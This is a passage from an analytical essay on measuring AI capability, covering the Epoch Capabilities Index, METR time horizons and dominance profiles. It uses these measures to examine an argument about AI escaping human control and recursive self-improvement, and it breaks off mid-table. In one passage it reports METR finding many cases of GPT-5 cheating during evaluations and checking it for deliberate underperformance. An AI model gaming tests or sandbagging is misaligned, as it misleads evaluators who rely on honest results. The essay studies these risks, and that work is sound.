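A defender can make the danger premise plausible by assuming that developers give their systems as much data as they can. A machine that learned far more efficiently than people would then soon be far more skilled as well. The orthogonality thesis is plausible too, since the scorer picks the tasks and their values. Chollet assumes that a learner tries to produce skilled programs and doesn't model why, so a high score doesn't determine what other goals the machine might have.

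Growth is therefore the premise in most doubt, because no one can measure priors and experience. The argument would also not cover machines that become dangerous through sheer quantity of training, and developers have built their most capable systems so far with enormous amounts of training. A defender who wants to cover those machines has to measure skill itself, however the machines acquired it, and find another way to combine skills at many tasks into one number.

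## Indices that combine many benchmarks into one score

A capability index uses statistics to estimate one score for a system from its results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking them. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), researchers historically used benchmarks mainly to show which method works best for some practical purpose, although some also hoped to measure general cognitive ability.

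The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. It covers well over a hundred language models, including nearly all the leading ones, so it easily meets the requirement that a measure apply to actual machines. It also has a trend over time, which universal intelligence and optimization power lack.

### One scale for models and tests

Averaging each model's results would be misleading, because models take different tests. A model that had taken only hard tests would look worse than one that had taken only easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) solves this by estimating benchmark difficulty and model capability together. If several models have taken the same two benchmarks, their scores show which one is harder. A chain of such overlaps can make an old model comparable with a new one that never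 took the same test.

Each model $m$ gets a capability $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Exam designers use a similar method, called item response theory, for individual questions. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores were close to the real ones.

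On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so GPT-4's predicted score is $\sigma(1.60)$, or 83%. The table adds an imaginary benchmark that is harder and has a steeper slope.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0 | 1 | 83% | 93% |
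| Imaginary harder benchmark | 2.5 | 3 | 6% | 61% |

The same gap in capability produces a difference of 10 percentage points on one test and 55 on the other, so a jump in a single benchmark score is a poor measure of how much a model has improved.

### Why "twice as capable" has no meaning

The data can't determine the scale's zero point or its unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set both by convention, giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

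Ratios of scores depend on these conventions. GPT-5's score is 1.9 times that of Anthropic's Claude 2 on the paper's scale (2.65 against 1.40) but only about 1.3 times on the public one (150 against 119.5). Changing the zero or unit doesn't affect ratios of gaps between scores, although new data can. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the paper's scale, and it would still be halfway with a different zero or unit. According to Epoch, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

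That would make the index an interval scale, which the growth premise needs. But the equal steps come from the choice of a logistic curve. Suppose we write $A = e^{C}$ for a model's capability and $B = e^{D}$ for a benchmark's difficulty. The formula becomes

$$\text{score} = \frac{A^{\alpha}}{A^{\alpha} + B^{\alpha}},$$

and every prediction is exactly the same as before. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Measured by $A$, those models were improving by about 73% a year, compounding. So the benchmark results fit steady growth and exponential growth equally well.

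A sudden change in the speed of progress depends less on the choice of scale than the straightness of the trend does. If progress abruptly doubles in speed on one scale, it also doubles at that moment on any smooth rescaling, because the rescaling stretches the trend by the same factor just before and just after the break. Breaks in an index's trend are therefore more useful than its straightness when looking for evidence of an intelligence explosion.

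### How much one number captures

The formula gives each model a single capability, a simplifying assumption that Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case." The fitted formula still works fairly well, accounting for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of its errors follow a pattern, with several Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google DeepMind's Gemini models did the reverse.

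Other researchers have tested the assumption with factor analysis and principal component analysis, which look for a few underlying scores that account for most of the differences between models. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that the first component accounted for about 80% of the variance among 77 models, and the first three together for about 97%. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) covered only 29 models but 27 tasks, and concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) describe the models better than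 one.

The largest of these samples contains less information than its size suggests, because many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals. Still, in all the studies, models that do well on one test mostly do well on others.

Ho and colleagues report that Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch, analyzed nearly the same data that Epoch uses for its index and found two components that explain most of the variance. The larger one roughly matches the index. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a mix common in Claude models.

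The second component can be as large as the gaps between leading models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Which model is more capable depends on the work, because Astra scores 170 for mathematics, a record at the time, but only 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167.

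### The general factor in people

Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He attributed this to a general factor, *g*, which accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in a typical set of human mental tests. Language models might therefore seem to have a more unified intelligence than people.

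But the size of a general factor depends heavily on what is in the sample. Among children aged 4 to 16, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed are correlated because older children are better at all three, and nobody infers that one faculty produces them. Training compute may have the same effect among language models as age has among children. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so a sample that runs from tiny models to very large ones will have a large first component however the models work internally.

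The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that test scores can have a general factor even if there is no general ability. Suppose people have 100 small, unrelated abilities, and every test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. In a set of ten such tests, the first component will account for about 55% of the variance, slightly more than *g* usually does. Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that a general factor could also arise if abilities help one another develop, as reading helps a child learn history.

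Which explanation is correct matters to the risk argument. If one underlying ability produces all the scores, a rise in the index means that the machine has also improved at untested tasks, perhaps including those that would let it escape human control. If the scores rise together because developers have so far improved everything at once, a new training method could improve the tested skills without improving the others, or improve one dangerous skill without changing the index. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

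### What has happened to the pace

Progress on the index has roughly doubled in speed since the start of 2024. Ho and colleagues' method dated the acceleration to April 2024, and a later Epoch AI analysis of data going back to December 2021 gave the same month. In September 2026, Epoch AI instead compared reasoning models, which first came out in September 2024, with other models.

| Comparison | Slower pace | Faster pace | Ratio |
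|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, before and after April 2024 | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95 |
| Epoch's longer series, before and after April 2024 | about 8 points a year | about 15 points a year | about 1.9 |
| Epoch in September 2026, non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | about 2.3 |

The three rows share much of their data, so they are not independent findings. Ho and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data with no speed-up, and it detected one 38% of the time. They recommend using it only to flag possible speed-ups for a closer look.

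Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI progress. Three showed strong evidence of a speed-up: the ECI, the length of task that models can complete, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On the fourth, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, progress had continued along a straight line. Epoch cautions that the first three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes them easy targets for reinforcement learning. The ECI may therefore overstate how much faster AI is improving at other tasks, such as persuading people or running an organisation.

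In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Extending the September trend to that month gives about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. The comparison is not exact, because Epoch had switched the index to a new statistical model a week earlier (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

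Evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research differs between companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that research progress at Anthropic has about doubled in speed, mostly because AI is helping. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times.

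By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. Google adds that AI is automating some parts of this work, but that people remain involved.

Both could be right, since they concern different companies. An index's trend is weak evidence about causes, so it can't settle the matter. Ho and colleagues estimate that multiplying training compute by ten adds about 0.39 units, and that better algorithms add about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. If a company's compute grew more slowly while AI sped up its research on algorithms, the two changes could cancel out and the index would keep rising in a straight line. Evidence about how much of the work still needs people is more direct.

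Even without further acceleration, scores will eventually pass any fixed level if they keep rising by 14 points a year and the scale still measures something that high.

### The top of the scale

Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models get nearly everything right and their scores barely differ. On the imaginary benchmark in the table, a model with a capability of 4 should score 98.9%, and one with a capability of 5 should score 99.9%. That difference of one percentage point represents a full unit of capability, or nearly two years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found, and a few mistakes in the answer key could hide it. Combining benchmarks avoids this problem as long as some harder ones remain.

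Perfect scores are a problem because no finite capability gives exactly 100% on a logistic curve. A statistician may have to replace 100% with a slightly lower score, and the choice of replacement can greatly change the estimated capability. If one hypothetical benchmark were the only evidence, treating a perfect score as 99% would imply a capability of 4.03, while treating it as 99.9% would imply 4.80. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identifies this weakness in the new version of the index.

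By contrast, few models have done well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so there is little evidence of how hard they are. Ho and colleagues think their own difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are probably too high.

The index's formula has no maximum, as Epoch notes, but a model that solved every problem in every benchmark could be anywhere above the hardest one. The index can keep rising only if people keep finding harder problems whose answers they can mark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, already find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

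Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend to October 2028 and projected a capability score of about 4.4, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They say it is unclear what a given score means, or what a model two "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" ahead could do. Even with the extrapolation, their method doesn't identify a score at which people would lose control of AI.

### Which tests, and training for them

The choice of benchmarks affects a combined score much as the weighting of environments affects a universal intelligence score. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight, although the questions would be the same. Their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and some benchmarks contain many errors. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that of eight benchmarks Epoch had recently reviewed,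 one passed, three were flawed, and four came with too little information to judge.

A defender of the risk argument could build an index from tests that matter for control. Epoch already publishes a separate index for cybersecurity. An index for control would have a single meaning and be more relevant to the danger premise, but it would rest on fewer results, and its tests would still have to resemble the real situations they are meant to represent.

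Developers can also train models for the tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a student to pass the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Epoch suspects that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more than others, which would inflate those models' scores on the index.

Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two earned 65% of the marks on average. In an earlier attempt, AI had failed every task. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models at the top of the index and found that neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Models have improved, but one can get a record score on the index and still fall short at an ordinary office job.

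### No person on the scale

The ECI ranks only AI systems, so it can't show by itself when they surpass people. Hong and colleagues observe that benchmark designers often calibrate their tests to show progress over earlier AI rather than to compare AI with people.

One could try to add a person to the index by giving them the tests. People get about 94% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to. With no correction for guessing, the formula converts this to a capability of 2.75, slightly above GPT-5. But most adults would score close to zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and that score would put them far below GPT-4. A single number describes language models fairly well because models that are better at mathematics are usually better at pronouns too. The differences between people and models don't follow this pattern, so the formula can't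 place a person well on the same scale. Choosing an expert for every test would produce a higher score, but it would describe a group rather than one person.

A defender could say that machines are past the human level once they beat the best people on every benchmark in the index. This standard is clear, and machines may soon meet it, but it compares them with people one test at a time and doesn't use the combined score. Ho and colleagues instead relate their scale to people by converting a model's capability into the length of task it can complete, measured in human working time. The conversion fits well, explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length across the models they checked.

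## The length of task an AI can complete

Measuring AI by human working time gives the score a real-world unit, which an index of benchmarks lacks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, scores a model by the length of task it can complete, measured as the time a skilled person needs for the task. If a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take people an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour. Estimates so far range from 2 seconds to about a working week, and the trend has convinced many people that AI is improving exponentially.

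### From timed people to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. A 3-second task is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. An 8-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30.

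Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, spent 2,529 hours attempting most of these tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. AI models then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success at a task of length $t$, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses in its index. But Epoch estimates a benchmark's difficulty from how well AI models do on it, while METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it.

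Suppose a model solves 75% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of 2-hour tasks. The natural logarithm of its odds of success is $\ln(0.75/0.25)$, or 1.10, on the shorter tasks and $\ln(0.35/0.65)$, or −0.62, on the longer ones. The logarithm falls by 1.72 over three doublings of task length, so $\beta$, the fall per doubling, is about 0.57. At the 50% horizon, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero. That point is 1.10/0.57, or about 1.9, doublings above 15 minutes, which gives a horizon of 57 minutes. The same curve gives the model's chance of success at other task lengths.

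| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 13 seconds | 99% |
| 11 minutes | 80% |
| 57 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 15% |

With real data, the curve can't pass through every point, so the fit picks the one closest to the results overall.

### From two seconds to a working week

In the original study, GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the result, extrapolated the trend and predicted that in under five years AI would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

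Progress has been faster than that trend. In early 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the new estimates show horizons growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months. The post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending.

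By then, the tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models well. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite contained few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

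Kinniment and colleagues published a revised suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If horizons had grown from o3's 110 minutes at the original rate, they would have reached only about 10 hours by September 2026.

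The trend is more certain than any single horizon, because a mistake in a task's human time affects all the models that attempt it. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could be anything from about 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time could also be affected if more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which the reanalysis couldn't test.

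### What an hour means

This unit is attractive for the risk argument because people already understand it. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long an AI can work by itself. AI agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because METR wants tasks that nobody could easily split among many workers, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

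A task's length in human hours also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues used a small set of fixes to METR's own software as test tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI models did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and worse than expected from the maintainers' times. If the same ratio held for longer work, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an insider between two and eight hours.

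The scale compares AI with people more directly than the Epoch index does, but it has no point marked "human level". METR times people's successful attempts but doesn't calculate horizons for people. In the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the tasks longer than a minute succeeded. A model that succeeds at half of the week-long tasks may therefore be no less reliable than the professionals who tried them. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

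A defender of the growth premise could instead choose a threshold based on human performance. Kwa and colleagues use one month, or 167 working hours, partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that could do a task better than most experts could in a month would surpass people at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Ngo's standard covers all kinds of intellectual work, but Kwa and colleagues say their forecasts concern only a one-month horizon on software tasks.

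### Beyond the longest task

The scale has no built-in maximum, and Kwa and colleagues note that a future AI could technically have an infinite horizon. But the scale depends on knowing how long tasks take people. Four attempts at a month-long task would need 668 hours of skilled work, more than a quarter of all the human time in the original study. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had to use an expert's estimate of the time for 29% of the tasks. A task that no person can complete has no human time, so the scale is least informative about the abilities in which machines would most exceed people.

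Equal steps on the scale may also be unequal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and let a task's difficulty for AI vary freely with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed again. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how difficulty changes for tasks much longer than those tested. If it levels off again, a small improvement in ability could raise a model's horizon from a week to a month.

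Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. The objection is sound, but it matters less for hours than for an index, because hours are meaningful even if they don't track a deeper quantity. Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of ability, before conversion into hours, also follow almost the same line over time as METR's horizons, so the flat stretch distorts some individual comparisons but does not create the overall trend.

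### The choice of success rate

The 50% success threshold is arbitrary, but the trend barely depends on it. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. The gap can be wider for later models. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Its results therefore leave out the level of reliability that matters for any plan in which a single mistake would be fatal.

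An AI that can try again might manage with less, but retrying helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more widely. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened only about 60% of the time. A model can't do some tasks even though they take people no longer than others it can do.

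### Other kinds of work

Nearly all of these tasks involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Combining them into a single number for AI as a whole would again require choosing weights.

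In some areas, how long a task takes people says little about whether AI can complete it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that this was the case for tasks about understanding videos. They also cite a 2026 study in which Mertens and colleagues found only a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. It is still possible to calculate a horizon in such cases, but a longer one may reflect hardly any increase in ability.

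Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources are limited or the situation changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. The similar rate supports the trend, but the worse performance on messier tasks is a reason not to read the horizon literally. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when reviewers judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

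The November 2026 revision also included work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results matter for the growth premise because choosing a research direction also takes judgement, and a machine that lacks it may need people to guide its self-improvement.

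Like the ADeLe scales, the horizon is consistent with the orthogonality thesis as long as the model tries to do the tasks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning during tests. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but it also found many cases of cheating. METR now checks for cheating before it calculates a horizon.

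### Developers with and without AI

Field studies instead measure how much faster people work when they have AI. In 2025 METR ran a trial with experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that AI made them 19% slower, when the best models already had horizons of about an hour.

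The two findings are compatible. The programmers in the trial were insiders, who need far less time than the contractors whose completion times METR used to set its task lengths, and their code had to satisfy other people as well as automatic tests. Still, the trial is a reason not to infer an AI's usefulness from its time horizon.

It is also out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) announced new data on how AI speeds up developers. The follow-up results suggested a speed-up, but the size of the effect was hard to estimate, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. If developers leave out the tasks where AI helps them most, such a trial will understate the benefit.

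Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a research note for METR, Kwa (2026) calculates from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before. That is a strong assumption, because AI can easily produce more lines than a job needs, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

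### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is the most direct measurement so far of whether AI is speeding up its own improvement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

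The main public evidence comes from a capability index rather than time horizons. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch index, which also covers its unreleased models. METR compared how fast scores have grown since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
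| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz observes that without the unreleased models, someone could argue for a single jump with no lasting change of pace.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

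*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the 80% figure. Research also uses computing power for experiments, and a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to buy more of it. In the paper's model, progress is proportional to $\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$. Doubling both doubles the pace of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. On this view, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. This matters for how far self-improvement can go, because a machine that makes researchers more productive doesn't by itself supply the chips for their experiments.

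Outsiders can't check a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers to accelerate. METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk, and to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

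It is also unclear whether the speed-up appears in time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that a rise of a given size on Epoch's index corresponds to roughly the same percentage increase in time horizon, whatever the starting score. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and this relationship still holds, the time horizons of its models should now be doubling about every two months, not every 3.6 months. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a trend fitted over several years would average out a recent change, and the time horizons of the newest models are the least certain.

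The assessment supports the growth premise, since it suggests that AI is already helping to improve AI at a measurable rate. It doesn't show that the rate will keep rising, as an intelligence explosion would require. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates by naive extrapolation that superintelligence could follow within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. The evidence also mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's index, like Epoch's, doesn't show where humans fall on its scale.

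METR judged danger separately from growth. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

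## Dominance across many abilities instead of one score

One way to avoid choosing weights for different kinds of work is to give up the single number and keep a capability profile, a list of separate scores for each ability. One system then dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability in the profile and better on at least one. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scores of systems A and B on ability $i$, A dominates B when

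$$a_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i \quad\text{and}\quad a_j > b_j \text{ for some } j.$$

Häggström writes, in a footnote to the reply to Müller and Cannon, that intelligence has many dimensions and that increasing an agent's intelligence should mean increasing it on one or more of them without decreasing it on any other. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is similar, but it requires a large lead, and only in "virtually all" domains of interest.

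Dominance doesn't require weighting the abilities or measuring them in a common unit. It depends only on the order of scores within each ability, so replacing every system's score on an ability with its logarithm doesn't change which system dominates.

### The premises in terms of dominance

The growth premise becomes the claim that machines will come to dominate people by a wide margin. The margin must be wide because a machine that equalled a person at everything else and was slightly faster at arithmetic would already dominate that person. Defining a margin requires a meaningful scale for each ability, but it doesn't require comparing a lead in memory with a lead in mathematics.

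The danger premise is plausible on this reading. If the list is complete, it includes whatever skills people rely on to keep control of a machine, and the machine is far better at all of them. A defender of the risk argument doesn't need to know which skills those are.

The orthogonality thesis becomes the claim that more or less any profile of abilities can go with more or less any final goal. This is plausible as long as the score for ethical reasoning measures the quality of the reasoning and not whether the system acts on it.

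Dominance also suits the idea of machines that build better machines, because if each machine dominates the one that built it, the last dominates the first. Bostrom's "virtually all" doesn't guarantee this. Suppose we count a system as more intelligent if it is better on nine of ten abilities. Ten designs could then form a circle in which each is more intelligent than the next and the tenth is more intelligent than the first, so a chain of apparent improvements could lead back to the original design. This happens if the order from best to worst is designs 1 to 10 on ability 1, designs 2 to 10 followed by design 1 on ability 2, and so on.

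### How often one system dominates another

Dominance leaves many pairs of systems unranked. Suppose two systems have random scores on ten independent abilities, with no ties. Each has a $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, chance of being better on all ten, so the chance that one dominates the other is 1 in 512. With 18 abilities, the number of scales in ADeLe, that chance would be 1 in 131,072.

Real abilities tend to be positively correlated, which makes dominance more common. The table assumes that scores on ten abilities follow bell curves and that every pair of abilities has the same correlation.

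| Correlation between abilities | Chance that one system dominates the other |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 46% |
| 1 | 100% |

In the second row, where the correlation is 0.5, the first system's lead on each ability behaves like a random number drawn for that ability minus another random number shared by all ten. The first system leads on all ten abilities if the shared number is the lowest of the eleven, which has a 1 in 11 chance. The second system leads on all ten if the shared number is the highest, so the chance that either system leads on all ten is 2 in 11, or about 18%.

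Language models' scores on different tests are strongly correlated, so newer models should often dominate older ones. But those correlations provide little evidence about how a person compares with a machine.

The growth premise is about machines that keep improving, not random pairs. If they improve on every ability while people stay roughly the same, they will eventually dominate people, even if the abilities are unrelated. But when this happens depends on the ability that improves most slowly. A machine could be far ahead on nine abilities for decades and still not count as more intelligent than a person because it lags on a tenth.

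### Why the list can't include everything

Dominance becomes useless when agents are compared in every computable environment. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter call a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. They prove that, over all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing.

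The proof gives each policy what Leike and Hutter call "buddy environments". For example, a brilliant agent doesn't dominate an idle one. At some point the two must act differently after the same history. An environment can reproduce this history and then give the maximum reward forever to an agent that stays idle, and nothing to an agent that does what the brilliant one does. The idle agent does better there. The program needs only the finite history and one action, so the environment is always computable.

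AIXI, which has the highest possible universal intelligence, therefore dominates no other agent. If "more intelligent" meant dominance across all computable environments, the growth premise would be false, because no machine could surpass a person. Considering only simple environments wouldn't necessarily help. Leike and Hutter note that the environments in their proof have finitely many states, so the theorem also holds for much smaller collections of environments.

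So somebody has to choose a shorter list, and adding or removing a single ability can change whether a machine dominates people. A sceptic can put off accepting the growth premise by finding another ability at which people are better.

Psychology can suggest which abilities to list, but it doesn't settle the choice. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human mental tests. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the full range of abilities.) They leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind, not the body. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensory and motor abilities half of the total score. A language model without a body could never dominate a healthy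 adult on a list that includes motor skills, whatever their weight.

### Why votes don't produce a good ranking

One could try to rank the remaining pairs by treating each ability as a voter and each AI system as a candidate. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example of what can go wrong, in which three models, A, B and C, are tested on nine tasks and a fourth model, D, is added later.

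| Number of tasks | Best to worst | After D arrives |
|---|---|---|
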